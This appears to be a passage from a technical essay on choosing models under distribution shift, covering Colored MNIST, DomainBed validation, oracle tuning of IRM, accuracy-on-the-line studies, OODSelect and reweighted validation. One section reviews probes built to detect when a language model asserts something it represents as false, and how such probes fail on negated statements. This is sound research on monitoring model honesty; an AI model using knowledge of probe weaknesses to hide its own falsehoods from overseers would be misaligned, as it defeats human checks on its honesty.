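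When the sources are "+80%" and "-90%", a model trained only on "+80%" learns that red means 1, which is right for 10% of the images in "-90%". A model trained only on "-90%" learns that red means 0, which is right for 20% of the images in "+80%". The average is 15%. If both models follow colour in only a share s of the cases where it conflicts with shape, the average is 0.75 − 0.60s, which is still below one half whenever s exceeds 0.42. A model that used shape would score 75%, but colour is the better predictor within each domain, so training on a single domain does not favour shape. The best available score is then 50%, from a model that has learned nothing.

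Such a model probably came from the start of training. If the procedure chose only hyperparameters, retraining with them on both sources should have produced a shape-based model with about 72% accuracy, since any reasonable learning rate would produce one. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz count the choice of checkpoint as part of model selection, and they rule out early stopping only for the oracle. An almost untrained checkpoint would score 50% in the cross-validation and 50% on the target, as observed. A few algorithms have results like CORAL's 59.5% with a standard error of 8.2, which suggests that some repetitions selected a trained model.

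A company that obtained these scores would at least have a warning, because a best score of only 50% on a left-out hospital in a two-class problem means that something in the data reverses between the two hospitals. In the case that leads to 10% accuracy, the company would instead see a reassuring score of 85%.

These results also affect DomainBed's general findings. Averaged over seven datasets, ERM scores 66.6% with source validation and 63.2% with leave-one-domain-out validation. Colored MNIST accounts for 2.1 points of this 3.4-point difference. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves say that source validation's better results do not make it the right way to choose hyperparameters, and the case against leave-one-domain-out validation is even weaker if most of it comes from a dataset with two source domains.

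### Bad selection or bad candidates

A selected model might score 10% because the selection procedure missed a better model in the pool or because the pool had none. Comparing source validation with oracle selection shows which is true. The next table makes this comparison for the "-90%" target, with the 75% scored by a perfect shape rule as the reference point.

| Algorithm | Source validation | Oracle | Points lost in selection | Points missing from the pool |
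|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 | 28.7 | 18.7 | 46.3 |
| IRM | 10.2 | 58.5 | 48.3 | 16.5 |
| V-REx | 10.2 | 55.2 | 45.0 | 19.8 |
| ARM | 10.2 | 27.9 | 17.7 | 47.1 |

For ERM, training is a larger problem than selection, because none of the twenty models would beat a coin toss on the target even if a developer could compare them on labelled target data. The networks do learn something about shape. In an appendix to the preprint of the V-REx paper, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), Krueger and colleagues tracked an ERM network during training. Within a few epochs its accuracy settled at about 85% on the sources and 15% on the target, but its accuracy on greyscale images kept improving, so it was learning shape while still classifying by colour.

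For IRM and V-REx, most of the lost target accuracy comes from selection. Their pools contained much better models that source validation did not select. The formula implies that a model with 58.5% accuracy on the target follows colour in about a quarter of the conflicts and scores about 77.5% on the sources. That is seven or eight points below a colour-based model, and with thousands of validation images, sampling error is far too small to close the gap.

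The division is approximate because oracle selection used only final checkpoints. A better model may have existed partway through training, in which case selection accounts for more of the lost accuracy than the table shows, and the pool of models for less. The two procedures also chose from slightly different candidates, which may be why IRM's result on the "+80%" target is slightly lower with the oracle (72.5%) than without it (73.3%).

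A second reservation is that an oracle score near 50% doesn't show that a model has learned anything. A model that has learned nothing scores 50% on the "-90%" domain, which beats every model that decides mainly by colour. MMD, an algorithm that makes the network's internal features similar across domains, has an oracle score of 50.6% with a standard error of only 0.2, so the selected model is almost certainly guessing. About 40 of the 48 points that IRM gains from oracle selection could come from not using colour, without any ability to recognise digits. IRM's best models do recognise digits to some extent, but their 58.5% accuracy is only 8.5 points better than guessing and too low for use in a hospital.

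Twenty settings may be too few to contain a good IRM or V-REx model. Krueger and colleagues drew 340 random settings for each of several harder versions of Colored MNIST, in which the source domains also differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades of colour. At the levels of imbalance they highlight, V-REx beat 50% on the target in 4.4% of runs with class imbalance, 23.7% with digit imbalance and 2.0% with colour imbalance. IRM never beat 50% at these levels. If 4.4% of settings succeed, a pool of twenty has a 41% chance of containing none. The standard dataset is easier, so this figure illustrates the risk but is not an estimate for DomainBed.

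Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did test whether more settings would help, but only for ERM on PACS, a set of pictures in four styles (art, cartoons, photographs and sketches). Going from 20 settings to 100 barely changed accuracy under source validation, which went from 85.5% to 85.2%, but oracle accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.0%. The larger pool seems to have contained better models that source validation did not select.

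Across all seven datasets, oracle selection improves ERM's average from 66.6% to 68.7%. (The paper's text reports a gain of 2.3 points, but the figures in its table give 2.1.) Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, together account for 1.9 of the 2.1 points, and oracle selection hardly changes ERM's results on the other five datasets.

The selection procedure also affects which algorithm appears better. DomainBed's best-known conclusion is that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point on average. This is correct for source validation and for the oracle, but CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation. On Colored MNIST alone, IRM leads ERM by half a point with source validation and by ten points with the oracle. The half-point lead results from poor model selection, so it is not evidence that IRM cannot learn to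 ignore colour.

### How IRM came to score 66.9%

The original results for IRM were much more encouraging. Arjovsky and colleagues trained each method ten times on the "+90%" and "+80%" domains and tested it on "-90%".

| Model | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Perfect shape rule | 75 | 75 |

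IRM came within about six points of a network given no colour information. ERM's source accuracy was more than 16 points higher than IRM's, so selecting on source accuracy would have picked ERM. The 2019 paper gives no method for choosing the penalty weight and other settings on Colored MNIST. In its synthetic regression experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues tuned the penalty on one of the three training environments.

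Krueger and colleagues report, from the published code, that the Colored MNIST experiments "tune on the test set". They say they raised this with the authors privately and in their own 2020 preprint, before DomainBed appeared. The 66.9% is therefore an oracle result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz co-wrote the 2019 paper with two others, and their later recommendations would have required it to label the result that way.

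For their experiment on the standard dataset, Krueger and colleagues reused the exact hyperparameters from 2019 and replaced only the penalty, which gave V-REx a target accuracy of 68.7%. Those settings had been tuned on the target, so the V-REx score also depends on target data. They disclosed this by striking through the results obtained that way. When they ran V-REx in DomainBed with source validation, it averaged 52.1% over the three targets, compared with 52.0% for ERM and 51.8% for IRM. The 68.7% is for the reversed domain alone, so it is not directly comparable with the 52.1%, but an average of 52% on this dataset comes from two results near 73% and one near 10%.

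Tuning mattered so much because these methods are sensitive to timing. In the 2020 preprint, target accuracy depended heavily on the epoch at which the penalty becomes strong, with the best results at around 100 epochs. Krueger and colleagues suggest that if the penalty comes too early, the network has not yet learned any useful features, and the easiest way to satisfy the penalty is to make the same prediction for every image. If it comes too late, they suggest, the network has already memorised its training images. The loss is then close to zero in every source domain, so the penalty is too, and it no longer pushes the network away from colour.

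They also propose setting the timing from source data alone, by strengthening the penalty when accuracy on the training images begins to rise above accuracy on held-out source images. On Colored MNIST, that moment coincided with the best target accuracy. However, they derived the rule from Colored MNIST runs, so they describe it as a hypothesis that needs testing on another task. The rule would also set only one of the hyperparameters.

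Selecting on target data can also pick the wrong model. On the "-90%" domain, a model that predicts the opposite of what colour indicates would score 90%, and oracle selection would choose it over any model based on shape. In the random search with 340 settings, Krueger and colleagues counted a run as satisfactory only if its source accuracy was higher than its target accuracy, because the reverse usually meant that the model had learned a rule such as "not color". IRM's 2019 result meets this criterion, with 70.8% on the sources and 66.9% on the target.

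The 66.9% is good evidence that IRM can produce a model that mostly ignores colour when its weights are fitted only on source data. But DomainBed's 10.2% is the best available estimate of what a developer would obtain without labelled target data. Even DomainBed's oracle result for IRM, 58.5%, is lower than the original 66.9%, though the two experiments used different networks and searches.

Oracle selection remained in use on this dataset after DomainBed. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023) reports Colored MNIST results averaged over ten runs and states that it used test-domain validation for every method. This is a fair way to compare the pools of models the methods produce, but the accuracies describe what a developer could achieve with labels from the target domain.

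Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (May 2026) still report that ERM, IRM, V-REx and three other established methods "collapse to around 10%" on the reversed domain, while their own method reaches 76%. DomainBed's source-validation results for the same six methods lie between 9.9% and 10.2%. A baseline of 10% is a reasonable summary of ERM, whose best model scored only 28.7%. For IRM and V-REx, the 10% mainly reflects the selection procedure, because the same pools contained models that scored above 55%.

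## Checking whether source and target accuracy move in opposite directions in real data

The company cannot learn from Colored MNIST how often features reverse in real data, where nobody knows each feature's agreement rate and often nobody knows what the features are. Researchers therefore check whether the candidate models that are more accurate on the sources are also more accurate on the target.

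### Plotting one accuracy against the other

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, use a procedure with three steps:

1. Train many models on the source data, varying the architecture, the amount of training data, the random seed and the optimiser.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out source data and on labelled target data.
3. Plot each model as one point, with source accuracy on the horizontal axis and target accuracy on the vertical axis.

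Source validation picks the point farthest to the right, and oracle selection picks the highest one. Drawing the plot requires labelled target data, which the company doesn't have for the third hospital, so it can only learn from plots that others have drawn for similar shifts.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, list five shapes that the cloud of points can take. They take the first four from a large earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues, which never observed the fifth. (ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution, which here mean source and target.)

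| Shape of the cloud | Likely reason | Result of source validation |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | The shift is mild, and what helps on the sources helps on the target | A model at or near the best |
| Vertical line | Several features work equally well on the sources but not on the target | A good or a bad model, more or less by luck |
| Flat line at low target accuracy | The shift is so severe that nothing learned carries over | A bad model, but there was no good one |
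| No clear trend | Training reaches many different solutions, some of them poor even on the sources | Unreliable |
| Falling line | A feature that helps on the sources misleads on the target | A model at or near the worst |

By the two-feature formula, Colored MNIST candidates lie on a falling line with a slope of −6.5.

Miller and colleagues rescale both axes with the probit transform, which replaces each accuracy with the number of standard deviations from the mean below which that share of a normal distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The transform makes the trends straighter and keeps the order of the models, so source validation still picks the same one.

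### The case for trusting source validation

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and ran 100,000 evaluations of them and their checkpoints. On most of the shifts they tested, the points fell close to a rising line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in transformed target accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Source data | Target data | Models | R² |
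|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another image collection | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW (satellite images, 2002 to 2013) | Later satellite images, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
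| iWildCam (wildlife cameras), pretrained models | Cameras at new locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Models lose accuracy on the target, so the lines do not follow the diagonal, but the loss is predictable and their ranking stays the same. On CIFAR-10.2, changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the size of the training set moved models along the line. The company's twenty candidates differ in these same ways, so source validation is a good method for shifts like these.

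A strong correlation across thousands of very different models does not show that source validation can rank twenty similar ones, because R² depends on how widely the models vary. With an R² of 0.984, the line accounts for about 61 times as much variance as the scatter around it. If the company's candidates cover a tenth of the range in source accuracy and scatter just as much around the line, the variance due to the line falls by a factor of 100, and R² falls to about 0.38. For the pretrained iWildCam models, the same calculation gives 0.07. A low R² does little harm when the scatter is small in absolute terms, since the chosen model is still close to the best.

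Miller and colleagues also offer a theory of why the line appears. In their model the two classes are clouds of points in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ with spread σ. On the target the spread becomes γσ, and the centre μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction that has nothing to do with the trained models. For any linear classifier, with probability at least 1 − δ,

| Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) | ≤ (β/γσ) √( 2 ln(2/δ) / d )

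where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. With 100,000 dimensions, β/γσ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.004, or less than a fifth of a percentage point of accuracy. The points lie almost exactly on a line because a random direction in so many dimensions hardly overlaps with the direction any classifier uses.

A reversed feature breaks this assumption. On Colored MNIST the shift acts along colour, the direction most candidates rely on, so the overlap is as large as it can be. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can become highly non-linear if an adversary picks Δ after seeing the models. This can also happen without an adversary, if a natural shift changes the feature that training favours.

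They also report exceptions. Adding plain Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 test images gave an R² of only 0.44, which rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. The exception closest to the company's problem is Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. The target hospital supplied no training data and stains and scans its slides differently. Among models with 95% source accuracy, target accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. On a plot of target against source accuracy, these models form a nearly vertical line, so source validation gives almost no guidance in choosing among them.

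### Inverse relations that a narrow pool conceals

Teney and colleagues looked more closely at Camelyon17 and found that, within the vertical line, target accuracy falls as source accuracy rises. They took ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained with different random seeds, froze all but the last layer of each, and retrained that layer with ten new seeds. They saved a model for each number of epochs (passes through the training data) from one to ten, which gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 models trained by ordinary ERM.

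They also wanted models that ERM would not find by itself, so they repeated the retraining with a method that trains 24 copies of the last layer together and penalises copies that respond to the same features. The loss is

classification loss + λ × (sum over pairs of copies of the overlap between their gradients)

where a gradient records how a copy's output changes as each feature changes. They set λ to 10, a value they chose because it produced a wide range of source accuracies. The method gave 24,000 more models.

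In separate plots for each of the ten starting networks, longer training tended to raise source accuracy slightly and lower target accuracy. The ERM models covered such a narrow range of source accuracy that the pattern was sometimes visible only under magnification. The diversified models extended that range in both directions. In several plots, target accuracy rose with source accuracy to a peak and then fell.

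To explain why others had missed this, Teney and colleagues kept only the ERM models trained for ten epochs and put all ten starting networks on one plot. A vertical line replaced the falling trend, as in Wenzel's study. Fixing the number of epochs removes the variation that produces the trend, and pooling the starting networks hides any trend that remains, because some of them have much higher target accuracy than others at every epoch. Varying the architecture does not do much to reveal the trend either, since different architectures trained in the same way tend to learn similar features.

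Some studies have hidden the relation between source and target accuracy more directly, by discarding every model that did poorly in source validation before comparing the rest. Teney and colleagues cite a benchmark whose creators tuned all methods for source accuracy, got 98% to 99% on the sources every time, and reported no correlation with target accuracy. DomainBed's published averages have the same limitation because they include only models chosen by a selection procedure.

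Teney and colleagues tested five more datasets and found that source and target accuracy were inversely related, to varying degrees, in four of them. They trained standard networks with ERM and several common variants, using ten seeds for each, and plotted the accuracy after every epoch. The trade-off was clearest on a dataset of research papers whose distribution changes over time and on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. It held between methods and between epochs of a single run. A developer who stops training when source accuracy peaks would therefore pick a worse checkpoint than one who could measure target accuracy.

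The Camelyon17 result is a ranking reversal on real hospital data, but it is weaker than the one on Colored MNIST in two ways. Nobody has identified a feature that points to the wrong label in the new hospital, and the worst models that Miller and colleagues describe are no better than chance, with no sign that they fall far below it. The trend is also clearest among models trained with a method designed to make them differ. A company that trained twenty ordinary models would mostly see the vertical line, and bad luck would hurt its choice more than a systematic preference for the wrong model. Waterbirds is a better example of a misleading feature, but researchers built the dataset to contain one. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how often inverse relations occur, and their datasets are not a random sample that could be used to do so.

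Their results also do not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. On Camelyon17, methods that add knowledge about the task have beaten both the best source accuracy and the best target accuracy in those results.

### How noisy labels tilt the line

On the satellite images in FMoW, Miller and colleagues found that target accuracy rose with source accuracy along one of their straightest lines. Sanyal and colleagues reversed this trend by changing the training data. They used a version of FMoW in which the geographic region partly predicts which of 30 kinds of object an image shows, replaced labels at random with probability 0.5, and fine-tuned more than 400 networks of five architectures. They used the ordinary FMoW test set as the target.

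| Training labels | Networks plotted | Relation of source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Those that fit every training label | Positive |
| Half of them noisy | Those that fit every training label | Negative |
| Half of them noisy | Those that do not | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

The region also predicts the label in the first row, so that row shows that a spurious feature alone was not enough to make target accuracy fall as source accuracy rose. An additional experiment suggests that the feature was still necessary, since noise without it did not produce this pattern either.

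The two-feature formula explains the first row. With clean labels, a network that recognises the object well is more accurate than one that relies on region, on both the sources and the target. The formula explains the second row less easily, because relabelling a satellite image presumably leaves its region unchanged, and noise of that kind gives the spurious feature no advantage. Sanyal and colleagues' explanation, that memorising wrong labels makes a network sensitive to irrelevant details, fits this row better.

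A 50% label error rate is far higher than most developers would accept, and the third row suggests that stopping training before the network memorises the errors is an easy precaution. For the company, the experiment is mainly a reason to be cautious about relying on published plots. Two developers could use the same satellite images and the same target and see opposite trends, depending on how accurate their training labels are and how long they train.

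### Whether the benchmarks contain a reversal to find

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the benchmarks contain no harmful shift in a spurious correlation and so cannot show whether a model relies on one. If they are right, the many rising lines in these plots don't show that features that reverse are rare or that source validation is usually safe.

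In a simple example, candidates are trained on the usual Colored MNIST sources, where colour agrees with the label 85% of the time, and tested on a target where it agrees 80% of the time. By the two-feature formula, a candidate that follows colour in a share s of disagreements scores 0.75 + 0.10s on the sources and 0.75 + 0.05s on the target. The points lie exactly on a rising line with a slope of one half, and all the improvement along it comes from relying more on colour. A researcher who saw this plot would conclude that better models generalise better, and could not tell from it that all of them might fail in the next domain.

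Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark of this kind *misspecified*, meaning it does not test what its users want to test. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. The central condition is that the spurious correlation reverses or weakens enough in the target. When the conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears. The central condition also appears in an earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*.

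They then audited image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found accuracy on the line in most of them. They recommend testing robustness to spurious correlations on datasets without it, avoiding averaging over datasets, and looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that can change the relation between a feature and a label.

If a benchmark that tests for spurious features cannot show a strong positive linear correlation between source and target accuracy, then a benchmark that shows one does not test for them. But a benchmark without this correlation may also fail to test for them. For example, Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 breaks the correlation, and there is no reason to think that the noise makes any feature point to the wrong class.

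The audit weakens DomainBed's finding that no algorithm clearly beats ERM, because ERM would be hard to beat on data where every useful correlation carries over. But if target accuracy rises with source accuracy across a real change of camera or country, then source validation works for choosing a model under that change, regardless of what the benchmark fails to test. It is still unclear whether the shifts that companies face resemble the ones that benchmark makers collected, and the plots can't show this.

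Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work, gives a medical example where source and target accuracy may not rise together. In a set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model can learn to detect the tube. Held-out images from the same collection also show these tubes, so a model that relies on them would score well in source validation.

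This is a serious failure but not a reversal. In a clinic that scans undiagnosed patients, nobody has a tube yet, so the feature is absent rather than associated with being healthy. A model that relied on it completely would call everyone healthy. If one patient in ten has a collapsed lung, the model would be right 90% of the time and miss every case. Overall accuracy would look high even on the target, so the company would need to measure accuracy among patients who have the condition.

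### Searching for a falling line inside a rising one

Target accuracy is an average over many examples, so it can rise while accuracy on some of them falls. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present OODSelect, a method that searches a benchmark's target data for such examples.

1. Train between 710 and 4,200 models on the source domains, varying the architecture, pretraining and hyperparameters.
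2. Record each model's accuracy on held-out source data.
3. Build a table with a row for each model and a column for each target example, with a 1 where the model is right and a 0 where it is wrong.
4. Choose a subset size S and give every target example a weight between 0 and 1.
5. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between source accuracy and weighted target accuracy as low as possible, with a penalty λ(S − sum of weights)² that holds the total weight near S.
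6. Compute the correlation again on models that played no part in choosing the weights.

Salaudeen and colleagues use 60% of the models to fit the weights, 20% to choose among configurations and 20% for the final test. They repeat the search for many subset sizes and recommend reporting the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The table gives results for the seven target sets. Pearson correlations measure how well the transformed accuracies fit a straight line, and rank correlations compare only the order of the models.

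| Target data | Correlation on all target data | Largest inverse subset | Correlation on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (photographs) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
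| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The rank correlation on the subset is positive for two of the seven. Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlations doesn't change their conclusions, which is fair for the chest X-rays but not for PACS or hospital 5 at these sizes. Source validation depends only on the order of the models, so the last column is the one that matters for model selection.

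The rank correlations on the full target data are also lower. For hospital 5, the rank correlation is 0.48, while the Pearson correlation is 0.80. If source and target accuracy are jointly normal after rescaling, a rank correlation of 0.48 means that, of two models picked at random, the one with higher source accuracy is also more accurate on the target about two times in three. That is better than guessing but much worse than a correlation of 0.80 suggests. The difference probably comes from a minority of weak models that are inaccurate on both source and target and so raise the Pearson correlation.

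Three studies found different relationships between source and target accuracy on Camelyon17. Miller and colleagues found no precise trend. Teney and colleagues found that target accuracy fell as source accuracy rose among models with the same starting network. Across the 944 models trained for OODSelect, the two accuracies clearly rise together. All three used images from the same dataset, so much of the difference must come from the models, and the correlation depends on which models are compared as much as on the shift.

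### Whether the search manufactures what it finds

One objection is that anyone who searches through 71,433 X-rays for a subset with a negative correlation will find one. This objection has some merit because the covariance between source accuracy and target accuracy is the average of the covariances for the individual examples. Even if that average is strongly positive, some examples will have negative covariances, and the search selects those examples.

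The negative correlations for those examples are not an accident of which models were trained, because the pattern also appears in models that were not used to find it. For a subset of 30,000 chest X-rays, the correlation among the test models was −0.99. The pattern also persisted, though more weakly, when the fitting and test models came from different families of architecture. Sampling error would not explain this. About 1,080 of the 1,800 chest X-ray models go into fitting the weights, so the correlation for any one image has a sampling error of about 0.03. Selecting on errors of that size could produce a negative correlation among the fitting models, but it would not carry over to the test models.

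Salaudeen and colleagues ran several other controls:

- Random subsets kept the positive correlation of the full data once they were reasonably large.
- Subsets chosen because their images were far from the source images in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, often had positive correlations, so unusual appearance alone does not explain the result.
- Separate searches at different subset sizes selected overlapping examples more often than chance would produce.
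- Subsets of the examples that models most often got wrong usually had correlations near zero, which they take as evidence that the search does not just find hard or mislabelled examples.

The last of these is the least convincing. Suppose models are between 60% and 90% accurate on correctly labelled images in a two-class task. On mislabelled images, the same models score between 40% and 10%, and the better ones score lower. Mislabelled target images therefore make target accuracy fall as source accuracy rises in every new set of models, even without a spurious feature. The hardest chest X-rays show a similar pattern. Their correlation is zero in subsets of up to 1,000, where nearly all models are probably wrong, but reaches −0.44 in a subset of 7,500. For hospital 5, the 2,500 hardest images have a rank correlation of −0.74.

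Another result from the same work counts against mislabelling as the main cause. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models that had not been trained on the source data for these tasks. Their accuracy on the source data and on the selected subsets rose together, with correlations of at least 0.94 for the chest X-rays and 0.62 for VLCS. If most of the labels in the subsets were wrong, the vision-language models that did better on the source data should also have done worse on the subsets. The inverse relation seems to depend on training on the source data, as it would if the models had learned a source-specific feature. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that this does not show that vision-language models are robust, since they may have seen these public datasets during training.

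The subset sizes need more careful interpretation than the correlations. Suppose that source and target accuracy are inversely related on 5,000 X-rays, and that every model classifies another 50,000 correctly. Accuracy on all 55,000 is then a constant plus one eleventh of the accuracy on the 5,000. Adding a constant and rescaling do not affect a correlation, so the correlation on all 55,000 is the same as on the 5,000, apart from a slight distortion by the probit transform. The search can therefore enlarge a subset by adding examples on which the models do not differ. The share of patients on whom better models do worse could be far smaller than the 77% figure for chest X-rays.

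The controls hold out models but not target examples. Showing that a subset represents a recognisable kind of patient would require describing it, finding new X-rays that fit the description and checking that source and target accuracy are still negatively related. The chest X-ray data include clinical records, which help with the description. The share of images labelled as having no finding is nearly the same in the subset (39%) and the full target data (38%), but the share labelled "Pleural Other" is higher in the subset (68%, compared with 61%). The subset also differs in sex, race and the presence of support devices. These differences are modest and do not show which feature misled the models. On Terra Incognita, the bobcats in the subset are more often partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the excluded ones tend to stand in the centre of the picture in daylight. Automatically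 generated descriptions of the other image subsets were inconsistent.

OODSelect therefore gives good evidence that benchmarks where target accuracy rises with source accuracy overall contain examples on which it falls. These are ranking reversals within a domain. Many of the models still do better than chance on these examples, and all of them do on the selected Camelyon17 images. The practical risk for the company is a different mix of patients at the third hospital. If that hospital mostly treats the kind of patient that the subset over-represents, source validation could pick the wrong model there, even if it picks the right one for the benchmark's target domain as a whole.

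### Truth probes and negated statements

Research on detecting falsehoods in language models shows a clearer reversal. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a language model's internal activations as input. Researchers train probes on true and false statements, hoping to recognise when a model asserts something it represents as false. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two published methods and found that probes that did well on simple statements failed to generalise to negated ones. For example, a probe that correctly classifies "Paris is in France" may misclassify "Paris is not in France".

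Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest an explanation that matches the Colored MNIST design. A language model may represent a feature that correlates with truth in one set of statements and with falsehood in another, and a probe trained on the first set can pick it up. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, find one direction in the activations that separates true from false statements in general, and a second that separates them one way for affirmative statements and the opposite way for negated ones.

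Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. If a probe puts weight g on the general direction and h on the one that depends on negation, its score is roughly

t(g + ph)

On affirmative statements this is t(g + h), and on negated ones it is t(g − h). When h > g > 0, the probe classifies affirmative statements correctly and negated ones incorrectly, apart from noise, so its accuracy on negated statements falls below chance.

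The second direction's relation to truth reverses completely when a statement is negated. Even so, source validation does not necessarily favour the bad probe. A probe with g = 1 and h = 0 gives every affirmative statement the same score as a probe with g = 0.4 and h = 0.6, so validation on affirmative statements cannot tell them apart, even though only the first is right about negated statements. On a scatter plot of target accuracy against source accuracy, such probes would form a vertical line, whereas on Colored MNIST the colour rule scores highest in source validation.

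The remedy is also easier than in the third hospital, because anyone can write negated sentences. If the source data contains equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the second direction no longer predicts truth on average. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their opposites improved generalisation. These experiments used language models from 2023 and 2024, so probes may behave differently on current ones. A probe that works on negated statements could also still depend on some other feature whose correlation with truth reverses in statements nobody has tested.

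## Reweighting the validation data when the misleading feature is known

On Colored MNIST, colour disagrees with the label on 15% of the validation images, and the colour rule gets all of them wrong. A developer who knows that colour is misleading can find these counterexamples by comparing each image's colour with its label, and give them more weight in validation. The company could do the same with its scans if it suspected a particular feature, such as the type of scanner, and had a record of which scanner produced each image. Neither case requires data from the target domain.

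### Weighting the validation images

Let q be colour's agreement rate in the validation data, here 0.85, and let p be the agreement rate that the developer wants the weighted data to have. The procedure has four steps:

1. Separate the validation images whose colour agrees with the label from those whose colour disagrees.
2. Give each agreeing image the weight p/q and each disagreeing image the weight (1 − p)/(1 − q).
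3. For each candidate, add up the weights of the images it classifies correctly and divide by the total weight.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest weighted accuracy.

Setting p to 0.5 makes colour uninformative and gives weights of 0.5/0.85 and 0.5/0.15. Setting p to 0.1, the agreement rate in the "-90%" domain, gives weights of 0.1/0.85 and 0.9/0.15, and the weighted accuracy then estimates target accuracy.

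| Validation images | Share | Weight, p = 0.5 | Weight, p = 0.1 | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees with label | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 100% | 75% |
| Colour disagrees with label | 0.15 | 3.33 | 6.00 | 0% | 75% |

The colour rule's weighted accuracy is p, so it scores 50% with the first set of weights and 10% with the second. The shape rule scores 75% with both. A candidate that follows colour in a share s of the cases where colour and shape conflict scores 0.75 + s(p − 0.75), which is the two-feature formula with p in place of the source agreement rate.

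Any p below 0.75 therefore ranks the candidates correctly for this target. The developer needs to know that colour will be less reliable than shape, but not by how much. With balanced weights (p = 0.5), DomainBed's best IRM models, which have 58.5% accuracy on the target, would score about 69% and a model based on colour would score 50%, so the developer would have kept the IRM models that source validation discarded.

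The value of p matters more if some candidate has learned the opposite of the colour rule. With p = 0.1 that candidate would win, as it would under oracle selection, but with p = 0.5 it scores only 50%. Balanced weights are therefore safer for a developer who distrusts colour but doesn't know how it will correlate with the label in the target domain.

### The assumption and the cost

Weighted accuracy matches target accuracy only if the relation between colour and label is all that changes. Among images with the same label and colour, everything else must have the same distribution in the sources and the target, and the labels must occur in the same proportions. Colored MNIST meets these conditions by construction. The third hospital might also have older patients or noisier scans, which would make the estimate wrong, though not necessarily the ranking. (These weights depend on the label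 as well as the image, unlike weights based on the density of unlabelled target images.)

Weighting also makes the validation set less informative, because a few images decide most of the score. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted images that would give about the same precision:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = n / ( p²/q + (1 − p)²/(1 − q) )

| Weighting | Effective size of 9,300 images | Hoeffding margin for twenty candidates |
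|---|---|---|
| None | 9,300 | 1.9 points |
| p = 0.5 | about 4,800 | 2.6 points |
| p = 0.1 | about 1,700 | 4.4 points |

The last column uses the earlier bound with the effective size in place of n. The resulting loss of precision is tolerable for Colored MNIST. With p = 0.1, there is a 95% probability that the top-scoring candidate's target accuracy is at most 8.8 points below the best candidate's. If the pool contains the shape rule, the top-scoring candidate is then right on at least 66% of target images.

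### Judging candidates by their worst group

A developer can avoid choosing p by using *worst-group accuracy*, which is a candidate's lowest accuracy over the groups defined by label and colour. Colored MNIST has four such groups, since each image is red or green and labelled 0 or 1. The colour rule scores zero because it is wrong on every green image labelled 1 and every red image labelled 0. The shape rule scores 75%, and a candidate between the two scores 0.75(1 − s).

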